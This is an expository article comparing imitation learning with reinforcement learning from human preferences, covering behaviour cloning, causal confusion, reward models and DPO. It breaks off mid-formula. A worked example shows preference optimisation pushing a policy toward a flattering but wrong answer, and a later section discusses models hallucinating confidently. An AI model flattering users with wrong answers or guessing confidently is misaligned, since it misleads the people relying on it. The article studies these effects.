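# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human preferences: user ratings as a kind of behaviour

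## Copying demonstrations and optimising preferences: the two procedures

Imitation learning and preference-based reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine-learning system on data from people. In imitation learning, people do a task, and the system learns to do it as they did. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people judge attempts at the task, and the system learns to produce what they rate highly. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots) usually apply both to the same model, one after the other.

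Copying demonstrations and optimising preferences both learn from human behaviour, though they look different. Pressing a thumbs-up button under an answer is an action, just as writing an answer is, and a model that predicts the button press is a model of human behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether learning from ratings is therefore a form of imitation, and much of the disagreement depends on which stage of which procedure they have in mind.

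### Copying what people do

Both procedures use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward, a number that scores what happened. The state is the information that the modeller assumes an action depends on. An action is the unit of behaviour that is recorded and that the system learns to predict, such as a steering angle, a word, a whole answer or a button press. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and one possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

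A demonstration is a record of a person, the demonstrator, doing the task the learner has to learn. For a self-driving car, it might be hours of camera images, each paired with the steering angle the driver chose. The record contains no reward, and the driver need not be skilled. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which sets out the problem formally, allows the "expert" to be any policy, optimal or not.

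The simplest use of such records is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning, that is, by learning to predict a label from an input. The input is the state and the label is the recorded action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and E is the average over all recorded state-action pairs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses this form of the loss, with the robot's goal and its history of observations as the state. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to the driver's actual choice, the loss on that example is 0.11; if it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.3. When demonstrators act differently in the same state, the loss is smallest if the policy's probability for each action, including bad ones,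 equals the frequency with which they take it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model is the same procedure under another name. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take the state to be the question plus however much of the answer already exists, take the action to be the next token, and use answers that people have written as the demonstrations. The loss becomes

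L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(next token | question, answer so far) ]

with the sum running over the tokens of the written answer. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents, uses the name behaviour cloning for exactly this loss, apart from dividing each sum by the length of the answer. Lambert points out that it is also the loss of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web. What changes is the data, and the fact that the question's tokens no longer count towards the loss, so that the model learns to answer and not to ask. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers they wrote, using about 13,000 prompts.

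Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness called compounding error. Supervised learning normally assumes that future inputs will resemble the training inputs, whatever the learner predicts. This assumption fails when actions come in a sequence, because each action helps determine the next state. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, treats this as what distinguishes behaviour cloning from standard supervised learning. For example, a cloned driver that drifts towards the verge sees a view of the road that no careful human recorded, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further.

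*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst-case bound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the demonstrator visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the policy's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by up to ε × T². At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing at this length.

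*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument that leads to a less extreme figure and makes the mechanism easier to see. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and is assumed to be completely lost from then on. With ε at 1%, this gives an average of about 37 bad steps over 100 steps, but only about half of one over 10 steps. Making the task ten times as long therefore produces about seventy times as many bad steps.

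Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the logarithmic loss above grows at most linearly with the length of the task if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's class of policies includes the demonstrator's own, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with length. Continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, can be much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with length, even in control systems that look benign. With discrete tokens, which language models produce, error grows at most polynomially. As a remedy for compounding errors, Ross and colleagues proposed asking the demonstrator what to do in the states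 the learner had reached, an early use of on-policy data (data collected in situations, or on outputs, that the learner itself produced). This reduces the growth in error to linear in tasks where the demonstrator could recover quickly from the learner's slips.

A learner can also use demonstrations without copying the actions directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper, defines the problem for optimal behaviour as finding a reward that the agent's observed behaviour maximises. Many rewards will fit (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so a method needs some further rule for choosing among them. Inferring a reward can still be worthwhile because, as Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function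 states an agent's preferences succinctly and carries over to other agents and to somewhat different settings. For example, a learner that only copies a driver swerving left around a pothole may not learn to avoid potholes elsewhere.

### Learning from verdicts

Copying demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. Alternatively, the machine can try the task and a person can judge the result. A rating is a person's recorded judgement of an output: a score, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between outputs. The person giving the rating is the rater. A comparison is a rating in which the rater picks the better of two outputs.

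Early systems learned from simple approval or disapproval. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches an agent and signals one or the other, for instance by pressing one key to reward and another to punish. The system fits a function that predicts this reinforcement for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone compared this method with learning from demonstrations. Sixteen undergraduates taught agents to balance a pole on a cart and to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Demonstrations gave better results overall, but the gap almost vanished when students who used demonstrations second were compared with students who used TAMER second. The groups were so small and lopsided that the researchers did not consider statistical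 significance. The work's lasting contribution is mainly the distinction between teaching by demonstrating actions and teaching by evaluating the agent's own.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to deep neural networks and used comparisons instead of scores. They wanted to train systems on tasks that are difficult for humans to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot that has many joints and a body unlike ours. Raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which they preferred. A network learned a reward function from those choices, a policy was trained on the network's predictions, and raters compared new clips of the policy, with all three processes running at once. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. Christiano and colleagues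 call the learned reward function a "preference-predictor". The term fits, and it makes a clean line between the two methods harder to draw, because this part of the system is a model of what a person will do next.

Most people now use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to mean the same recipe applied to language models, in which a reward model is fitted to ratings and a policy is then trained to score highly on it. Later work follows the version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019).

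Reinforcement learning from human preferences begins with a policy that can already write sensible text, usually the product of SFT. For each question x, the developers sample two answers, y₁ and y₂, from the policy, and a rater picks the better one. The two answers are the choice set, the options from which the rater is assumed to have chosen. Real projects often show more than two answers at once, because the rater then has to read the question only once to compare them all. Ziegler and colleagues showed four and asked for the best. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine and asked for a ranking, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Ziegler's team found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too, and the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

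Next comes the reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). Its link to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Training picks the scores that minimise

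L(r) = −E[ log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) ]

which is once more minus the logarithm of the probability of what a person did, with the rater's pick where the driver's steering angle used to be. For InstructGPT, Ouyang's team tested how far such a model carries over from one set of people to another. It predicted the choices of raters whose data had gone into it 72.4% of the time, and those of raters it had never met 69.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry assumption has a known flaw here: it makes a rater's mistakes die out as the gap in scores widens, whereas tired people press the wrong button at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for that by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

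The last stage trains the policy. In this setting the question is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends there. The policy π is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the answers y now coming from π itself. The reference policy π_ref is the starting policy, from which training penalises any move away. The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π gives. It depends on the order of the two: averaging over the reference policy's answers would give a different number. The coefficient β is the price of each unit of divergence.

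Ziegler's team used the penalty to keep some variety in the policy's answers and to keep them close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also helped define the task, since the raters judged style and the penalty kept the text coherent. People are largely no longer involved by this stage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored all the answers.

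This objective has an exact solution. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In the solution, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e raised to the power of reward/β, then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. An extra β of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by e, about 2.7. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however highly raters would have scored it. For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is too large to compute, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning.

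Rafailov's team built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this formula. DPO rearranges the formula so that the policy serves as the reward model, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO and RLHF are both forms of preference optimisation, which means any training that makes highly rated outputs more likely.

RLHF is no longer the only training a language model gets after pretraining. Lambert, in an edition of November 2026, describes it as one of several components, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. But it is still the component in which human approval guides the training.

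### One question, three answers

An invented example shows how much the results of the two procedures can differ. Suppose a question has only three possible answers: A is short and correct, B is long and correct, and C is wrong and flatters the person who asked. When people write answers, 60% write A, 30% write B and 10% write C. When people rate answers, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a score of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

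Given enough written answers, behaviour cloning produces A, B and C in the writers' proportions of 60/30/10. A reward model fitted to enough comparisons learns the gaps between the scores, and predicts that a rater who sees A next to C will pick C 88% of the time. Optimising the predicted ratings at β = 1, with the writers' distribution as the reference policy, gives weights of 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60 for A, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 for B and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for C. Dividing each by their total of 2.15 gives roughly 28/38/34. Halving β doubles the exponents, giving roughly 7/27/66.

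| | Copy of the writers | Optimised, β = 1 | Optimised, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct (score 0) | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| B: long, correct (score 1) | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| C: flattering, wrong (score 2) | 10% | 34% | 66% |
| Correct answers in all | 90% | 66% | 34% |
| Average predicted score | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |

The predicted score rises from left to right, while the share of correct answers falls. The reward model makes no errors in predicting these raters' preferences, and they prefer C.

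The penalty stops the policy from answering C every time. Always answering C would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the writers' distribution is log 10, about 2.30, so at β = 1 the objective is −0.30. Leaving the writers' distribution unchanged scores 0.50, and the 28/38/34 blend scores 0.77, the highest possible value. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches always answering C, and as β grows, it approaches the writers' 60/30/10 distribution.

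In this example, inverse reinforcement learning on the same writers would rank the answers in the opposite order. If we assume that people write each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the writers' habits imply that A is worth 0.69 more than B and 1.79 more than C. Both rewards come from human choices, but one comes from choices about what to write and the other from choices about what to approve of.

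Training has produced three models in this example. The copy of the writer takes a question and returns an answer. The copy of the rater takes a question with two answers and returns a choice between them, but cannot answer the question itself. Both are copies in the same sense, because both come from fitting probabilities to recorded human acts. The third model is the policy that maximises the copied rater's approval. It takes a question and returns an answer, as the copied writer does, but nobody in the data answers as it does, since the writers gave C one time in ten and the raters wrote nothing. Human behaviour still affects this policy in two ways, through the scores and through the reference policy. The argument over whether preference optimisation is imitation is mostly about what to call this third model.

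## How the choice of state and action decides what is imitated

A learner can copy a person's behaviour only as the chosen states and actions describe it. Before training, a modeller must decide which information goes into the state and how much behaviour counts as one action. Two modellers who decide differently will get different imitators from the same recordings.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews two ways of modelling car trips. One treats the whole route as a single choice from a list of routes, and the other treats the trip as a series of choices, one at each junction. Suppose the commuters of a town use two routes that cross once, at a roundabout halfway. Half of them take main roads all the way and half take back roads all the way. A model that picks whole routes reproduces this exactly. A model that picks at each junction, with the current junction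 as its state, learns that half the cars leave the roundabout by the main road and half by the back road. It therefore sends a quarter of its trips along each of four combinations, two of which nobody drove. It predicts the turns at every junction with the right frequencies, but it gets the routes wrong because the drivers chose their whole route before leaving home and the state doesn't include that choice. The paper lists omitted memory and habitual plans among the things that break models of this kind.

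Adding the road the car arrived on to the state would fix the model. But adding everything available and relying on training to sort out what matters can fail, and researchers had seen this happen several times before anyone explained why.

### Too much in the state

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. One network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A second network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

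Training does not catch this because the rule "brake if the light is already on" is right on almost every recorded frame. Suppose 1,000 frames contain five stops, each with 20 frames of braking. The rule fails on the first frame of each stop, before the light comes on, and on the first frame after braking ends, while the light is still lit. It therefore makes ten errors and is 99% accurate, but those ten frames are the only ones in which the driver starts or stops braking. A car that follows the rule will never start to brake, since its light comes on only if it brakes.

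An input can accompany the demonstrator's action in the recordings without being a reason for it. De Haan and colleagues call a learner's reliance on such an input causal misidentification, and most later work calls it causal confusion. When the learner acts, its own actions produce the input, so the input no longer indicates what the demonstrator would do. This change in the states the policy encounters also causes compounding error. Oddly, giving the learner more information makes causal confusion worse.

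De Haan's team ran experiments on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the demonstrator's previous action in the state. The previous action was an extra number in the control tasks and a small symbol drawn on the screen in the games. Both versions predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the reward of the policy without the previous action rose towards the demonstrator's, while the policy with it needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the network given the symbol predicted held-out actions better but played worse. This is a problem in practice because predicting held-out demonstrations is the obvious way to test a clone before letting it act.

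In the driving results that de Haan and colleagues reprint from earlier work, no one had to add the misleading input. Those results compare two policies in a near-photorealistic video game, one that received the car's past positions and one that did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out data (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
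| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts vary a lot from run to run, but every driving measure gives the opposite ranking to the prediction score.

As a remedy, de Haan's team proposed training one network on inputs with random parts blanked out, and telling the network which parts are missing. The trained network contains a policy for every subset of the inputs. The team then finds the right subset either by running some of these policies and comparing their total reward, or by asking the demonstrator about states on which the policies disagree. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, the first method needed only a few tens of trial runs. Asking the demonstrator also worked on those two tasks, with far fewer questions than the method of Ross and colleagues needed, but it was ineffective on the Atari games. Both methods need information beyond the recordings,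 because a rule based on the brake light and a rule based on the pedestrian in the road can fit the same recordings equally well.

Later remedies mostly differ in where they get the extra knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action causes the problem, the "copycat" case, and so needs only recordings. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that the demonstrator acted on, but they tested it only on two small control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human was looking. This helps with distracting objects, but the method was not designed for the copycat problem.

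Objects in the background can mislead a learner, as past actions can. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a two-armed robot that had learned to pick up a cube and pass it from one arm to the other performed drastically worse after a mild change in the surroundings.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large robot policy fixed and trains a small network to correct it. When the policy is about to fail, an operator takes over, and the network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the action the policy intended. The natural design gives the network the intended action as an input, but Guo and colleagues prove that this makes learning the correction the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. The network can cancel the intended action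 by copying its input with the sign flipped, and it must then learn the operator's whole action. More data does not help, so they leave that input out. In a real socket-insertion task, their full method raised a robot's success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and attribute these failures to feedback, in which the learner's actions change its own inputs. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved under either diagnosis, since nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies avoid the problem by acting on the current observation alone, because adding history so often hurts performance. Such policies cannot remember which road they came by, as the commuters do. *BPP* instead uses a vision-language model to pick out the few past moments that matter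 for the task, and shows the policy only those.

### Too little in the state

A demonstrator may also act on something the learner cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two boxes, left and right, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator hears where the prize is and opens that box. The recordings contain only which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside.

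A clone trained on the recordings opens each box half the time, and no policy could do better without the message. In every recording in which the demonstrator opened the left box, the prize was there. So once the clone has opened the left box, its model predicts with certainty that the prize is there, when the true chance is one in two. The model's inputs don't distinguish the demonstrator's choice, which carried information about the prize, from the clone's own, which carries none. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) means that the action a was set from outside and not chosen for the usual reasons. The clone uses P(prize left | open left) = 1 where it should use P(prize left | do(open left)) = 1/2.

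With one move, the delusion only spoils a prediction. With several, it affects what the clone does next. Ortega's team simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A clone that does not know starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That is evidence against machine 3, whose chance should drop to

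0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8%

If the clone treats its own pull as though the demonstrator had made it, each term also picks up the probability that the demonstrator would have pulled machine 3:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%

So a losing pull has raised the clone's estimate from 20% to 33%, and it is now more likely to play machine 3 again. Such clones settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds. One played the same bad machine nineteen times and won five times. When Ortega and colleagues made the clone disregard its own pulls and learn only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. The conclusion rests on the formulas, and the six runs illustrate it but barely test it.

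To train a network that behaves this way, the demonstrator has to be present during training and still know the hidden fact. The learner acts, the demonstrator then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the learner gave to that choice. In practice this is close to what Ross and colleagues proposed against compounding error, but the reason for it is different. A clone that predicts the demonstrator perfectly has little to gain from Ross's procedure, whereas the self-delusion remains however good the clone is and however many recordings it has. Ortega and colleagues described learning to avoid the self-delusion from recordings alone as an open problem. They also point out that the clone's misreading of its own actions hardly matters if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar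 theorem, which states that cloning can match the demonstrator when no unobserved factor confounds the data. Cloning may fail otherwise, especially when the demonstrator and the learner act on different inputs.

Alternatively, the learner can ask the demonstrator when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines the state as the entire history of actions and observations, so it includes everything that both the imitator and the demonstrator have seen. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of these models gives that action. If one model gives an action 90% and another gives it 30%, the imitator takes it 30% of the time. With the probability left over after all actions are counted, it lets the demonstrator choose. The imitator counts only the demonstrator's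 actions as evidence when it updates its models, which rules out the slot-machine error.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agency, in which an agent has an intuitive sense of what kinds of restaurant three fussy clients like. Over about 32,800 time steps, about 12,300 of which would include a request, the imitator consulted the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the twenty runs. The guarantee requires that the demonstrator's true policy be among the models the imitator considers, and that the demonstrator remain available to answer the imitator's queries.

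### Writers who know more than the model

Language models trained on written answers are in a similar position to the clone with the boxes. A person who writes that a bridge opened in 1931 may have known it or looked it up. If the model has no such fact, the text teaches it to supply a year in a confident tone. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, puts the argument in one line of probability. Let h be what the writer knew and the model does not. The clone's distribution over texts x is

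P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

summed over the possible values of h. Sampling from this is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if one had observed it. The essay adds that the clone will ask for help at the writer's rate, which is too seldom if the writer knew more. The mismatch can run the other way too. A model that is better at mental arithmetic than the writer will still reach for the calculator as often as the writer did.

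Ortega's argument then applies to the text after the guess. A language model receives its own earlier words in the same form as everyone else's. If it has guessed 1931, it generates the following sentences as if an informed writer had written 1931. How much this matters again depends on whether the rest of the conversation reveals the truth.

Experiments provide good evidence for the main point, but the mechanism is less clear. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples slowly, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ordinary instruction data. They first asked a four-billion-parameter model five questions about each factual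 claim in the written answers, to see which claims it could already recall. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data with the same prompts, keeping only recalled claims, equal numbers of recalled and unrecalled claims, or only unrecalled claims.

When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on claims it could recall got 52% of its claims right, while the other two got 40% and 39%. It also declined to answ 214 times, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, even though all three training sets contained the same 302 refusals. This roughly fits the hidden-information argument, since a model whose training answers stop where its knowledge stops will learn to stop there too. However, the model that declined most often made only about 2,700 correct claims in total, compared with about 4,300 for the half-and-half model.

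In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) think much of the harm occurs because new facts overwrite old ones, mostly those stored in a similar way. They taught models invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. If the harm came from a cloned habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should be equally harmful, because the model knew neither. After a million facts, accuracy on real places the model used to get right fell by 39 percentage points with the city-like names and by at most 4 with the identifiers.

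This is strong evidence about facts the model once had, but weaker evidence about facts it never had, because Kaplan's team counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before fine-tuning. The bridge example involves a gap in knowledge, not forgetting. Becker's biographies test both gaps and forgetting, so both mechanisms probably contribute to those results. Neither mechanism explains why models still give false answers after the rest of their training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to most evaluations being graded in a way that makes guessing score better than expressing uncertainty.

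### How much behaviour counts as one action

The modeller also decides where one action ends and the next begins. For a language model, the action can be a token or the whole answer. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer the whole answer in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, because the tokens the model picks fully determine the text and any reward usually comes at the end. The choice doesn't affect training in plain behaviour cloning, because the fine-tuning loss already adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer.

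If each token is an action, a 200-token answer is a task with 200 steps, and errors can compound from one step to the next. Treating the whole answer as one action leaves a single step, so errors can't compound, but the task is no easier. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being a fatal mistake, the chance that the answer contains at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, and this becomes the error rate of the single step. A bound on imitation error may therefore look reassuring only because the actions are large, which shortens the horizon but raises the error rate per action.

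The natural standard for single tokens is whether the learner picks words as the writers did, but when the action is a whole answer, one can instead judge whether it is correct, regardless of wording. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, and Joshi and colleagues argue that a learner needs to produce only one of them, a weaker requirement that it can sometimes meet when copying fails.

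In robotics, changing the size of the action changes how the machine behaves. A policy that sends an arm 50 motor commands a second makes 500 decisions in ten seconds if each command is an action. If each action is instead a "chunk" of one second's commands, it makes ten. A slip can then affect the policy's choices at only ten points, which is attractive because errors in copying continuous commands can grow exponentially with the length of the task. But the policy uses no new observations while a chunk is running, so if a part slides out of the gripper early in the chunk, the arm carries on as planned for the rest of the second.

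This does more harm at some moments than at others. Guo and colleagues observe that in putting a peg into a hole, only the alignment needs high precision, while reaching and carrying leave more room for error. They note that one existing method keeps the chunks but adds small corrections based on what the robot senses while each chunk runs, which in effect gives it two sizes of action at once.

Actions can be larger still, such as the choice of the next goal. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes systems in which the person demonstrates only that choice, such as which object to fetch, and a separate controller works out the movements. One such system played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for learning systems. It imitated the player's choice of goals but learned the joystick movements by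 reinforcement learning, and it needed far less data than conventional imitation.

### When nobody recorded the actions

Most recorded human behaviour is video, which shows what happened but not which commands went to which muscles. Learning from it is called imitation from observation. The learner has a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … without the actions, and Zhang and colleagues classify the methods by how they make up for the missing actions.

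One approach is to reconstruct the actions. The learner first experiments with its own body and fits an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. It then uses this model to label the video with actions, and imitates the labelled behaviour by cloning. This works only to the extent that the states reveal the action. For example, a weak grip and a firm grip on the same cup may look the same on video until the cup slips.

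The alternative is to imitate the states instead of the actions. The learner gets a reward for being in states close to the demonstrator's at each moment, or for producing states that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's, and reinforcement learning finds actions that achieve this. Matching single states is not quite enough. Someone who walks clockwise round a block passes the same places as someone who walks anticlockwise, so a learner could match every place and still go the wrong way. Comparing pairs of successive states removes that ambiguity.

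The difficulty is clearer when the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has no action that corresponds to curling five fingers. It can copy a person only after someone has decided which of its states count as equivalent to which of the person's. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that learn such a correspondence, some from matched examples and some with only a little human supervision. Either way, the robot imitates the result the person achieved, as measured by that correspondence, and its movements can differ from the person's. A difference in camera angle causes a milder version of the same problem, and the usual solution is again to learn a description of the scene that does not depend on the viewpoint.

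### A button press as the action

In all of these cases, the demonstrator is someone doing the task. But the definitions do not require the task to be driving or writing. Let the state be a question together with two candidate answers, (x, y₁, y₂), and let the action b be the button that a rater presses, 1 or 2. A file of ratings is now a file of state–action pairs, and behaviour cloning applies to it as it stands:

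L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(b | x, y₁, y₂) ]

If the policy has the Bradley–Terry form, this loss is identical to the one used to train a reward model. So a rating is a demonstration for a learner that has to judge answers, but not for one that has to write them.

The earlier faults carry over to the new clone. If a rater looks up a fact before pressing the button, the rating depends on information the clone doesn't have. A rating may also depend on more than the behaviour being rated. Zhang and colleagues discuss TAMER, a system that learns from approval and disapproval and assumes that a person's verdict depends only on the learner's action and the situation it was in. A later method, COACH, assumes that the verdict also depends on how well the learner has been doing, because people praise the same action less once they expect it. If COACH is right, the learner's current policy belongs in the state.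 In tests with synthetic feedback, whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback matched their assumptions.

The cloned rater can compare two answers. It can also rank any number of answers, including ones no rater has seen, because the Bradley–Terry form gives each answer its own score. Each judgement is a single button press that does not affect the next question, so the cloned rater's errors do not compound as a cloned driver's do.

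Like the copied rater in the earlier example, it cannot answer the question, because it can only output "1" or "2". A judge is enough for choosing an action only when there are few enough possible actions to score them all. In a video game with a handful of joystick moves, TAMER can have its cloned judge score every move and then make the one with the highest score. A version built on a deep network ended up playing better than the people who had trained it. But a written answer of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10⁹⁴⁰ possibilities, which is too many to score.

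Something else therefore has to propose the answers. If a writing model produces a good answer one time in twenty, and a flawless judge picks the best of ten attempts, the result is good about 40% of the time, because in the other 60% none of the ten is good. Preference optimisation with a separate reward model instead uses the judge's scores to retrain the writing model.

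## The view that a rating is one more human choice to be modelled

Much of machine learning already consists of copying human judgements, so training a model to imitate a rater is not unusual. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, called imitation a dominant training paradigm that people don't normally think of as imitation. Image classifiers copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and speech recognisers copy transcribers. For someone labelling photographs, the photograph is the state and typing "dog" is the action. Rating is the same sort of task, with the item being rated as the state and the button press as the action.

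Christiano added that this isn't necessarily a useful way to think about such training, and said that imitation is rarer in reinforcement learning because someone has to define the reward. That exception narrowed a year later, when Christiano and colleagues trained their backflipping robot with a reward that a network had learned from raters' choices.

A more ambitious version of the view treats both demonstrations and ratings as evidence of what people want, rather than as behaviour to copy.

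### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model whatever a person does around a learning robot as a choice that roughly maximises the reward the person has in mind. To apply this, a modeller first specifies a choice set C, the options the person could have taken. A grounding function ψ then maps each option to a behaviour of the robot. The mapping is necessary because the reward r scores only robot behaviours, and a shove or a button press isn't one. Finally, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of choosing option c:

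P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several behaviours, their average reward replaces r. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst.

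Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from the idea that people settle for "good enough". If a modeller knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best reward, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy of all the probability rules with that shortfall, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. This derivation makes the rule a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

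A comparison is the easiest case. The choice set contains the two behaviours on show, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and each option grounds to itself. The formula becomes

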